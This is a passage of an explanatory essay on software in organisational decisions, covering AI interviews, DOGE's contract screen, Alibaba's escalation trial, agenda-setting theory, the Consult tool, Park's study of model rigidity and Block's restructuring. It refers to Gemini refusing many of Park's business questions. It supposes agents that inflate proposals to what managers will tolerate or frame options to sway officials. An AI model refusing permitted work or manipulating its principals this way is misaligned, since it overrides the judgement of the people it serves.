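For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 54 people still in the job a month later, and the human interviews to about 46. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, 48% thought retention would be worse with AI interviews and 13% thought it would be better.

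The later figures suggest that recruiters did not lower their standards for applicants whom the AI had interviewed. In both groups, about 82% of those who started work stayed for at least a month, so the extra recruits were no quicker to leave. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The most likely explanation is that recruiters had more information about applicants. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human interviewers also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough, whereas only about 7% of AI interviews ended that way. Some of the gain may therefore have come from applicants whose interviews a human would have ended early, and without the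 trial the firm would have had no reason to think it was losing them.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 7% had technical problems, and in 5% the applicant refused to talk to a machine. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, probably because they had not conducted it themselves. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm, which the paper discloses.

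Before the trial began, an algorithm had already scored online applicants by how much detail they gave when they first expressed interest, and the firm had screened out those below a threshold. Nobody randomised that step, so whether it loses good applicants is still unknown.

### Judging a contract by its first pages

Software can also pass on a case after reading too little of it. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order giving US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, Sahil Lavingia was assigned to screen the contracts. He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, and he wrote the first version of a screening program on his second day. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts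 the program had flagged, and published its findings that June.

The program used a language model to classify each contract as "munchable" or not, meaning whether the VA could cancel it, based on the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica notes that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already signed a contract for. He instructed the model to spare anything that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

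The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract, it entered "not found" in every field and flagged it anyway, because it had no evidence of direct clinical support. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which the contract describes as critical safety devices. Dorval's essay uses the term "silence" for how a program treats missing information, which in this case counted against the contract.

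The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said the department was examining all 76,000 of its contracts. He said VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each contract several times before a decision to cancel or reduce it, and that the department would not end services to veterans without a contingency plan. Lavingia likewise said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values. He told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

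It is unclear how much the flags influenced the outcome. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research, but it could not establish that the flag was the reason. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 and, ProPublica later reported, found significant errors in the lists the department had disclosed. Many VA employees said they couldn't see who had made the final decisions.

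A wrong flag is easier to correct than a wrong rejection in hiring, because the flagged contract reaches a person. That person has to open the contract to catch a mistake, because the program's stated reason is based on the same few pages as the mistake. In this screen, nobody would find the wasteful contracts that the program had failed to flag.

Yet DOGE seems to have looked for those errors. ProPublica found that every clarification added to the instructions in response to past errors dealt with the program flagging too few contracts, and Lavingia recalled that a colleague had probably complained that it wasn't aggressive enough. People who expect to find waste will notice when a list looks too short, but a recruiter with 30 strong applicants has no similar expectation that would lead her to notice missing ones.

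### When software decides whether to call a person

Escalation means passing a case from software to a person, or from one level of an organisation to a higher one. An escalation rule determines which cases get attention while the work is under way. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 field experiment on escalation, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace.

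Alibaba had built an agent on a language model to handle standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. From 15 to 31 August, 302 workers chosen at random supervised the agent on these standard chats and handled all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. One monitoring program called the supervisor when a request went beyond the agent's abilities, and another did so when a customer's words suggested frustration or doubt. Wang and colleagues call these technical and emotional escalations. Supervisors could also take over whenever they thought it necessary.

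Over all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%. Customer ratings and repeat contacts (customers coming back about the same problem within seven days) did not change significantly. On the standard chats alone, duration fell by about 15% and ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts on these chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, although an hour-by-hour analysis gave a significant rise of 2.5 points.

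Wang and colleagues then compared the standard chats in the supervised group with similar ones that other workers had handled from start to finish. They estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is misleading for large effects. Their "64.6 percent" fall for chats without escalation, for example, is really about 48%. With the durations converted, the results are:

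| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

People fully made up for the agent's limits after technical escalations, though it took them extra time, but they did not after emotional ones. However, chats were not escalated at random. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record, among other things. A chat in the emotional group had by definition gone badly, while its match had only started out the same way, so some of the difference would have appeared even if the agent had done nothing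 wrong.

The same bias should run in the opposite direction for the chats that the agent finished alone. The monitoring programs had found no trouble in them, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Those customers came back no more often than others, so the agent had probably solved their problems, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked its manner. Only about 17% of chats in the experiment received a rating. Still, the escalation rules missed a good deal of dissatisfaction. Alibaba could discover this because, unlike rejected job applicants, customers whose chats never escalate can still leave a rating or come back.

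Timing seems to explain much of the contrast between the two kinds of escalation. The frustration alarm tended to go off late in a chat, after the customer had been annoyed for some time, while technical escalations and unprompted takeovers came much earlier. Workers also put in less effort after an emotional escalation than after a technical one. They sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, compared with 10.0) and did less to seek information or offer solutions, though they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers make less effort when a chat looks too late to rescue.

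An earlier alarm might therefore help. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted got better results, but that doesn't prove it, because they chose which chats to take over. A more sensitive alarm would also interrupt them more often, and the workers were already handling about three chats at once.

Among workers who had the agent, ratings rose by 0.09 points on the chats they handled entirely by themselves, and these chats were 1.8% shorter. The workers switched to other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each customer. There were 16 times as many of these chats as standard ones, so the small gain in ratings offset the large loss on the standard chats.

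Alibaba's pay rules may have contributed to the improvement. The company paid workers by volume for standard chats but gave them a quality bonus for the chats they handled alone, so they had a financial reason to spend the time they saved on the customers whose ratings affected their pay.

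## How far can the choice and wording of options move a decision?

A manager who receives a finished proposal from a software agent often has only two convenient answers, yes and no, whereas an Alibaba supervisor who takes over a chat can write the customer any reply. In the 1970s, economists and political scientists began to work out how much power a yes-or-no choice gives to whoever writes the proposal.

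### A single proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an "agenda setter", a body such as a school board that proposes a budget for residents to vote on. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because it sincerely believes in schooling, and nobody else can propose an alternative.

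The model also fits a manager who rules on one department's budget. Suppose her ideal figure is 50, the fallback is 20, and she dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. The fallback is 30 below her ideal, so she accepts any proposal up to 80, which is 30 above it. The department asks for 80 and gets it. She is no better off than under the fallback, although she knew what she wanted and could have refused. A subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model gains real authority by knowing more than his superior, but this department only needs to know the largest budget she will accept.

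| Fallback | Budget she ends up with | Distance from her ideal of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 |

As long as the fallback is below the voter's ideal, a lower fallback produces a bigger budget. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them. In the example, raising this automatic budget from 20 to 40 lowers the final budget from 80 to 60.

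They suggested testing this in Oregon. School districts there needed voters' approval each year to spend more than a legal limit, which started at the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. By 1978 the limit was about 37 times the starting figure in every district, but the starting figures varied widely. Some districts therefore faced a much worse fallback than others, for reasons unrelated to their schools' current costs.

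A software agent gains nothing from a large budget, but its instructions can still lead it to request too much. It will probably do so if a company tells it to plan computing capacity and never let a service run short. If the vendor retrains the agent on which proposals managers accept, it may also learn to propose about as much as they will tolerate. A busy manager who rejects a proposal may have to draw up the plan herself by Friday, which is unattractive enough that she will accept a lot to avoid it.

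Still, she is in a stronger position than a voter because she can change the figure. If working out her own budget is as much trouble to her as a budget that misses her ideal by 10, she accepts proposals only up to 60. She can also get three more versions from the agent in seconds, though all three may lean towards large budgets for the same reason as the original.

### The order of votes

Order matters when several people decide together. Suppose the heads of finance, operations and legal must choose one of three suppliers by majority vote, and they rank them like this:

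| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A | B | C |
| Operations | B | C | A |
| Legal | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer supplier A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the agent that prepares the meeting puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. A wins overall if the agent starts with B against C, and B wins if it starts with A against C. The supplier that enters last always wins, even though the votes are counted correctly and no facts are hidden.

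The managers might anticipate this and vote strategically. When C enters last, the head of finance knows that A would lose to C in the second round, so she votes for B in the first, although she prefers A. B then beats C. Strategic voting changes which order leads to which winner, but the agent can still get any of the three results by choosing the right order. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that theorists had argued that strategic voting considerably reduces an agenda setter's power, but had considered only one special type of agenda. It finds that the setter's influence is greater under the other types that parliaments commonly use.

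Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, became interested in the subject when their large flying club was about to choose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. They had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research, which included experiments with voting committees, that it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda within a range of circumstances, though they did not know how wide that range was. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), reports that the effect clearly holds where members can hardly talk to one another, a restriction that most management meetings don't have.

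If one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins whatever the order of votes or other procedure. *No Way Out* (2025) notes that such an option exists under conditions that are fairly natural in politics. But it can't win if it is left off the list. Preliminary discussions at the flying club had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred before anybody voted, and a company might well use software to do that kind of narrowing.

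### Wording and defaults

Wording can change a choice even when the options stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Of the students told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 would die under it, which is the same result, 22% chose it.

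Defaults can have an effect of similar size. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% agreed, so most of the difference came from the opt-in default lowering agreement.

A permit agent could use either effect without withholding any information. It might write in its draft that an open-sided roof "meets 11 of 12 fire requirements" or that it "fails a fire requirement", and it might tick "refuse" in advance. But in both experiments, the participants faced imagined choices and had no special knowledge of the subject. An officer who has applied the same building code for ten years would probably be harder to sway, at least on the types of case she knows well.

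### Summaries without the evidence

Officers and ministers often receive a summary in place of the evidence. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from a body of evidence and passing on the inferences without the evidence. For example, an engineer might reduce a page of load calculations, with its assumptions and margins of error, to "the roof is safe". The recipient can ask whether the engineer is competent and whether the conclusion is plausible, but she can't check the inference itself. March and Simon concluded that the people who draw these inferences and pass them on hold much of the influence in an organisation.

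Public consultations involve a lot of uncertainty absorption. The UK government runs about 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort them. The software goes through all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit and approve. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and policy staff see how often each theme came up. Uncertainty absorption happens when the software and officials draw up the list, and again when the model assigns answers to themes.

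Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) had six expert reviewers go through the answers and correct Consult's themes where necessary. The incubator that built Consult also produced the evaluation.

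The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 60% of answers. The average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. This score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. For example, if the reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, those shares are a half and one, and the score is two thirds. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time, so Consult agreed with reviewers almost as closely as reviewers agreed with each other.

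The median check took 23 seconds. Answers that took reviewers 20 to 30 seconds to check averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 12 seconds, so the reviewers had time to do more than click. But Consult's choices were already ticked when the reviewers began, which made them the default. Agreement would probably have been lower if the reviewers had started with empty boxes.

The ranking of themes matters more for policy than the exact counts. Makinson and colleagues consider the corrections' effect on it negligible, and on most questions a theme moved by about one place on average. But on four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places. On the question where the rankings moved least, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277. After the corrections B led by 329 to 250, which would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked for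 the public's main point.

Consult was weakest at identifying reasons missing from its own list of themes. It used the label "Other", meant for such reasons, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when the reviewers thought they had given one. Not all 793 were real omissions, because reviewers also used "Other" for negative comments that were hard to place, or when they had overlooked an existing theme.

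Part of the problem arose outside the matching step. The reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had appeared on Consult's longer initial list, before the software condensed it and they edited the result. They thought they should have trusted the software's original themes more and changed them less. They also valued that those themes came from the responses alone and not from what officials expected people to say.

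The Independent Water Commission, which the government had asked to review the water industry in England and Wales, then gave Consult a larger test on its call for evidence. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240 and experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of human reviewers, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

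The government adds that Consult agreed with at least one of the groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. If agreement means identical labels, the two percentages imply that Consult matched each group between 60% and 69% of the time on average, which is still higher than 55%.

The checking had to be limited, because 22 hours is enough for only about 3,400 answers at the Scottish pace of 23 seconds each. The UK government had earlier promised that officials would always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them, using a dashboard with filters and a search function, but officials can do that without reading most of the responses.

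The format of a response partly determined how much of its evidence reached an expert unsummarised. According to the Independent Water Commission (2025), 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns, and the team combined answers from the two largest campaign surveys with the main analysis where the questions matched. Many water companies, regulators and charities sent long documents outside the questionnaire. Policy experts analysed each of these individually, so any uncertainty absorption was done by people who had the full text.

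In the Commission's results, sorting free text also identified a theme, nationalisation, that the list of options had left out. When the questionnaire asked which outcome mattered most, 17% of respondents chose "Other", more than chose any listed outcome except an improved water environment. Nationalisation was the most common theme in the 361 explanations they wrote, at 19%.

### Recommendations that the vendor has made unlikely

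Officials can compare a summary with the responses behind it, but customers can't directly inspect the values that a vendor trained into a language model, even though its recommendations depend partly on them. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) asks how far a customer can move a model from its usual recommendation. Park argues that the organisation's prompts and workflows and the user's questions can change the recommendation only within limits set by the vendor's training.

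Suppose a model must recommend A or B, and B is the cautious choice. Asked many times in neutral terms, it recommends B with probability p₀. A new prompt, such as one that mentions a financial crisis, changes the probability to p. Park measures the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(p ∥ p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

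This distance is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. The behavioural feasible set is every pattern of recommendations for which the distance is at most a budget, κ. The vendor mostly determines κ, which can differ between decisions. Better prompts can move the model within the set, but the organisation can't enlarge the set without access to the model's internal parameters.

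To reverse the recommendation, a prompt must push the probability of B below one half. The budget must therefore be at least the distance from p₀ to one half, which simplifies to

κ ≥ ½ ln(1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))).

If the model starts with a 60% probability of choosing B, the threshold is only 0.02 nats, but it rises to 0.51 nats at 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Changing the model's answer therefore takes a far larger budget when it nearly always gives the same answer than when it has a mild preference.

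Park tested two commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Llama Base was trained only to continue text, while Llama Instruct also went through post-training, in which a vendor teaches a model to follow instructions and steers it towards aims such as safety and honesty. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions.

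The test had 20 business scenarios. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either continue and monitor it (A) or halt production to find the source (B). Park gave each model each scenario in neutral terms and then with three kinds of pressure added: shareholders demanding profit, a threat of bankruptcy within months, and competitors gaining ground after choosing A. Park ran each version 50 times. A reversal means that B received at least half the answers before a pressure was added and less than half afterwards.

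| Model | Scenarios where B had at least half at baseline | Reversals, counting each pressure separately | Scenarios that at least one pressure reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 10 of 20 | 66.7% (20 of 30) | 10 of 10 |
| Llama Instruct | 19 of 20 | 8.8% (5 of 57) | 4 of 19 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 25.0% (15 of 60) | 8 of 20 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1.7% (1 of 60) | 1 of 20 |

The comparison between the two Llama models is the best evidence that post-training causes the rigidity, since they share the same architecture. But it can't separate the effect of the vendor's values from the effect of learning to follow instructions. Llama Base also appears flexible partly because it has hardly any preference. Where it favoured B, it chose B only 58% of the time on average. A model choosing at random 50 times would pick B less than half the time in about 44% of tests, even without any pressure.

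The choice of vendor mattered. One scenario asks whether a company should keep renewing subscriptions automatically, with the cancellation policy in small print, or let customers opt in. When the scenario included pressure from shareholders, GPT recommended keeping automatic renewal 49 times out of 50, and Claude never did. A company that switched between these vendors could get the opposite advice from the same prompt.

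### What the rigidity means

Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. The results for GPT are evidence against this as a general claim, since a sentence or two of pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in eight of 20 scenarios. In one of these eight, a form could either require customers to supply an extra piece of data (A) or leave it optional (B). GPT recommended B in all 50 neutral runs, all 50 runs under pressure from shareholders and all 50 under threat of bankruptcy. When told that competitors had chosen A, it recommended A in all 50 runs.

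Using Park's conservative estimate of the baseline, that move is about 2.6 nats, roughly four times the threshold for a reversal. If the budget for that scenario allowed a move that large, a tight budget can't explain why the other two pressures had no effect. Park never measures κ independently and offers the bound as a diagnostic, not as a description of how vendors train models. The bound is useful for describing how firmly a model prefers an answer, but it doesn't establish that the model can't give another.

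Some pressures also had the opposite of their intended effect. News that competitors had chosen A made Llama Instruct more likely to recommend B in nine of the 20 scenarios, and it produced none of that model's five reversals. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple and allowed only a one-letter answer, so a model could not propose a compromise such as extra testing while production continues. The cautious option was always B, so some of the preference for it may reflect a tendency to choose the second answer or that letter. All four models were small, and the results don't show whether pressure would sway larger ones from the same vendors more or less easily.

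A company buying such software may also want it to be rigid. GPT and Claude never reversed in the eight scenarios about physical safety and honesty, which included launching a product despite a potentially serious safety problem and giving stakeholders a forecast more precise than the facts allowed. Neither model would recommend a sales process designed to sell elderly customers more add-ons they often don't need. A good human adviser might well refuse too, and a company that fears lawsuits may welcome the refusal. Shareholder pressure has no bearing on whether food is safe, so a better test of flexibility would supply new evidence, such as a laboratory report that the contamination reading was an error.

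There is more reason to worry when both options are ordinary business choices. In one scenario, the choice is between keeping long-term contractors and making them employees with benefits. Claude recommended employment in every run under pressure from shareholders or competitors. It switched to contractors only under threat of bankruptcy, where it did so in all 50 runs. A small firm could reasonably prefer contractors well before it faced bankruptcy.

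Park's ranking experiment examines such preferences more directly, though only in the two Llama models. It presented eight decisions, such as how to cut costs or where to move a factory. Each decision came with separate requests from shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and advocates of sustainability, and each model ranked the five groups 50 times per decision. Llama Base put shareholders first in 69% of its 400 rankings and customers first in 8%. For Llama Instruct, the figures were 28% and 42%.

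The model favoured some groups over others both before and after post-training. Park measures this by giving each group a weight based on its average rank and adding up how far the weights are from equal. The total would be 0 if every group had the same average rank and 0.4 if the order never varied. It was 0.316 before post-training and 0.300 after, so the model favoured some groups about as strongly as before, although post-training changed which ones.

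This is evidence about the model's default ranking more than about how far the ranking can be moved, because Park didn't test whether an instruction such as "put employees first" would change it. Park's formula for this case suggests that changing it might be easy. Starting from Llama Instruct's average, the minimum budget for perfect balance is half of 0.300 squared, or 0.045 nats, which is less than a tenth of the budget needed to reverse a 90% preference. An organisation that knew the model had a ranking could therefore probably change it, but a manager who asks only for a recommendation on moving the factory has no particular reason to look for one.

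Park also suggests that some organisations may welcome a vendor's values because they settle internal arguments. If finance wants the cheapest site and personnel wants to protect jobs, an agent that reliably favours one side spares managers a dispute. Managers might then give the agent more of the decisions they find hardest to agree on, and over time get worse at settling disagreements themselves. Park has no data on whether this happens.

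## Can software do the coordinating work of managers?

An agent that reliably settles disputes between finance and personnel does part of a manager's job. Most of the job is more routine. A manager finds out what her staff are doing, tells whoever needs to know, assigns work and handles the problems her staff can't solve. The payments company Block plans to have software do much of this, and the AI company Anthropic has tried putting one AI agent in charge of another.

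### Questions that go up the hierarchy

In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, a hierarchy exists to answer questions. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who can solve rarer ones and passes up those she can't. The firm saves on training because it needn't teach everybody everything, but managers have to spend time on the questions they receive. Passing a question up also assigns work, because it takes each problem to someone who can solve it.

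Suppose a heating engineer meets 50 problems a week and solves 45 of them himself. His manager spends an hour on each of the other five, so in a 40-hour week she can manage eight engineers. Software could double the number she can manage, either by briefing her so well that each problem takes her half an hour or by helping the engineers solve half of those problems without her.

Both approaches save the firm the same amount of her time. With better briefings, she still rules on every exception, but she works from the software's description of the problem, which gives the software more influence through option framing. If the engineers are better equipped instead, half of the exceptions never reach her.

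### The part of the job that AI may not shorten

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, adds a limit to models of this kind. Farach, who works at Microsoft, treats AI as capital that reduces the time a manager spends on each worker, but only down to a floor:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK).

Here c is the share of a manager's time that each worker takes up, and c₀ is that share before the firm has any AI. K is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ is how effective it is. As K grows, the routine part, c₀ − f, shrinks towards zero, leaving only f, the share taken up by consequential decisions between alternatives that nobody can easily try out first. In Farach's example, AI tools can draft a newsroom's simple news items, but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

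The largest team a manager can handle is 1/c, so it can never exceed 1/f. Suppose one of the five hours the heating manager spends on each engineer goes on decisions of this kind. The table shows what happens as software removes the other four hours. It uses Farach's approximation for the number of managers at all levels.

| Routine work that software removes | Manager's hours per engineer | Largest team | Managers for 6,000 engineers |
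|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | about 860 |
| Half | 3 | 13 | about 490 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 29 | about 220 |
| All | 1 | 40 | about 150 |

Halving the routine work is enough to remove more than 40% of the management posts. Once the routine work is gone, better software of the same kind has no further effect, but cutting the remaining hour to 30 minutes would double the largest team to 80. If that remaining time were zero, teams could grow without limit, as earlier models of ever easier communication imply.

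Farach also calculates managers' pay, assuming that each manager receives a fixed share of her team's output and that team sizes are proportional to what managers can handle. If every manager has the same floor of one hour per worker, but the more skilled ones get more out of the software at first, they earn more for a while. The others eventually catch up, because everyone ends with a team of 40. The gap lasts only if managers have different floors. If two managers both start with eight workers, but one has a floor of two hours per worker and the other has a floor of one, they end with teams of 20 and 40. With Farach's illustrative labour share of 65%, the manager with the larger team then earns 57% more.

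Pay differences among managers can also rise and then partly fall back. In one of Farach's numerical examples, the Gini coefficient for managers' pay, which is 0 when all earn the same, rises from 0 to 0.279 and later falls towards 0.228. This happens when the managers with the lowest floors also benefit fastest from the software. The results cover a fixed pool of managers, so they leave out managers the firm no longer needs and the pay gap between managers and workers.

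Without a floor, inequality among managers of different skill keeps rising as the firm adds AI, if the more skilled managers gain more from it. An earlier version of the paper said a floor would leave the overall picture much the same, but Farach has since corrected this. The height of the floor therefore matters a good deal, and nobody has measured it. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud's study of more than 3,100 American public companies, which found fewer layers of management after firms adopted AI. That fits the predicted direction but can't show where the flattening will stop.

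The minimum amount of work left to managers may also change. Farach cites a benchmark in which AI models chose the best of several ways to proceed 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Training and advice from earlier attempts improved the models' performance, so the weakness may not be permanent. Where a firm can test alternatives cheaply, such as two versions of a web page, it can replace judgement with trials. A firm might also have a person make a decision that software could make, because it wants somebody to answer for the result.

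### Block's plan to do without middle managers

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, had just over 10,000 employees when its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced more than 4,000 job cuts in February 2026. He explained that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). Banking Dive reports that he described these tools as working alongside "smaller and flatter teams" and denied that trouble had prompted the decision. The cuts also have a more familiar explanation, because Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged and had already made several rounds of cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

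Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha explained the thinking behind the new structure in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia published on 31 March. They trace management back to the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent and a leader. They argue that hierarchies exist to pass information along, and that companies need many layers because one person can manage only three to eight others. Spotify, Zappos and Valve tried flatter structures. Dorsey and Botha think such experiments failed at scale because companies had no other way to pass information along.

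They propose that software should do this coordinating work, using two "world models". The company world model is a continuously updated picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. Software can compile it because Block's staff work remotely and leave written records of nearly everything. The customer world model is a picture of each customer's and merchant's finances, built from their transactions.

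Another layer of software would use the customer model to put together offers. If a restaurant is heading for a seasonal dip in cash, for example, the software would offer it a short loan with a suitable repayment schedule before the owner looks for one. When Block lacks the product needed for a suitable offer, that gap would go onto the list of things to build, in place of a product manager's guess.

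The plan has no permanent middle management and leaves three roles for people. Specialists build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each take charge of a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as merchants leaving in one part of the market, and can call on staff from several teams. "Player-coaches" develop other people's skills while still doing technical work.

The essay proposes delegating less to software than its title suggests. Software would take over passing on information, but people would still make decisions about ethical questions, new situations and anything where a mistake could be ruinous. Those are close to the decisions in Farach's floor. People would also still do much of the assigning, since a directly responsible individual has "full authority to pull resources" from other teams. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who decides when two such people want the same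 engineers in the same month, which is a decision for a middle manager in most companies. They say that the transition is at an early stage and that parts of it will probably break.

### What Block has put into use

The best-documented part of this work is the handling of code. Block's May letter to shareholders, filed as its *Form 8-K* (2026), describes Builderbot, a tool that compares each proposed change with a broad view of the company's systems. In a large company, one team's improvement can easily break something another team relies on, and preventing this is coordination in the ordinary sense. In the first half of April, Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes to the software that customers use. Builderbot was also making 15% of such changes almost by itself, with people only deciding whether to release them.

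Block adds that by mid-April, code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level. Part of that rise may reflect the smaller number of engineers. If Block cut its engineers by 40%, in line with its other staff, each remaining engineer would have to make 1.67 times as many changes to keep the total constant. With the rise Block reports, the total would have grown by about half. That is still a large increase in three months, though a count of changes doesn't measure how useful they were.

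Quality also seems to have improved. The rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But most of that quarter came before the job cuts, so the new structure can't explain much of the improvement, and Block attributes part of it to a wider effort on reliability.

By the summer, Block was describing a bigger role for the tool. Pulse 2.0 quotes the company's next letter, which says Block created Builderbot "to own orchestration", and reports that AI had helped to write nearly all production code changes. Code is a favourable place to start because engineers can test a change before releasing it, can usually reverse it afterwards, and have the whole history on record. A decision to move six engineers from one project to another has none of these advantages, so the figures for Builderbot don't show how well software would make it.

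Evidence for the company world model is thinner. Longport's *Block (Trans)*, a translated summary of the August earnings call, reports an executive's claim that Block's tools had produced "more unified context and memory across the company", but gives no measurement to support it. Block's two customer assistants, Moneybot and Managerbot, raise matters such as forgotten subscriptions or rising food costs without being asked. About 70% of conversations start this way. Block says Cash App customers who act on a recommendation are five times as likely to come back, but these customers were probably keener users to begin with.

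In July Block released Buzz, a workspace where employees and agents share the same channels. A Block engineer explains in *Buzz!* that an earlier agent had worked well but raised awkward questions, such as whose credentials a shared bot should use. Buzz avoids this problem by giving each agent its own account, cryptographic keys and permissions (PYMNTS, *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). A manager can then see which agent did what, and restrict an agent without restricting its user. At launch, the approval gates that would pause a workflow until a person agrees were unfinished, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Block had published no figures on use outside the company.

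Block now sells products based on the software it built to run itself. Faye (2026), in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*, reports from the November launch of these products, called Builderlab. Block's accounts of its own reorganisation therefore also advertise a product.

### Why the profits don't settle it

Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey says other businesses can copy the strategy. Block's results since the cuts have looked good, though how good depends on the measure. In the first quarter of 2026, Block reported a record adjusted operating income of $728 million, but an operating loss of $172 million under standard accounting rules.

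The third quarter was stronger. The amounts below come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) and two Taiwanese news services, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) and 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). The dollar changes are calculated from the published growth rates.

| Block, July to September 2026 | Amount ($ million) | Change on a year earlier ($ million) |
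|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | 923 | +442 |
| Cash App gross profit | 2,070 | +440 |
| Square gross profit | 1,160 | +142 |
| Losses on payments and loans | 602 | +238 |
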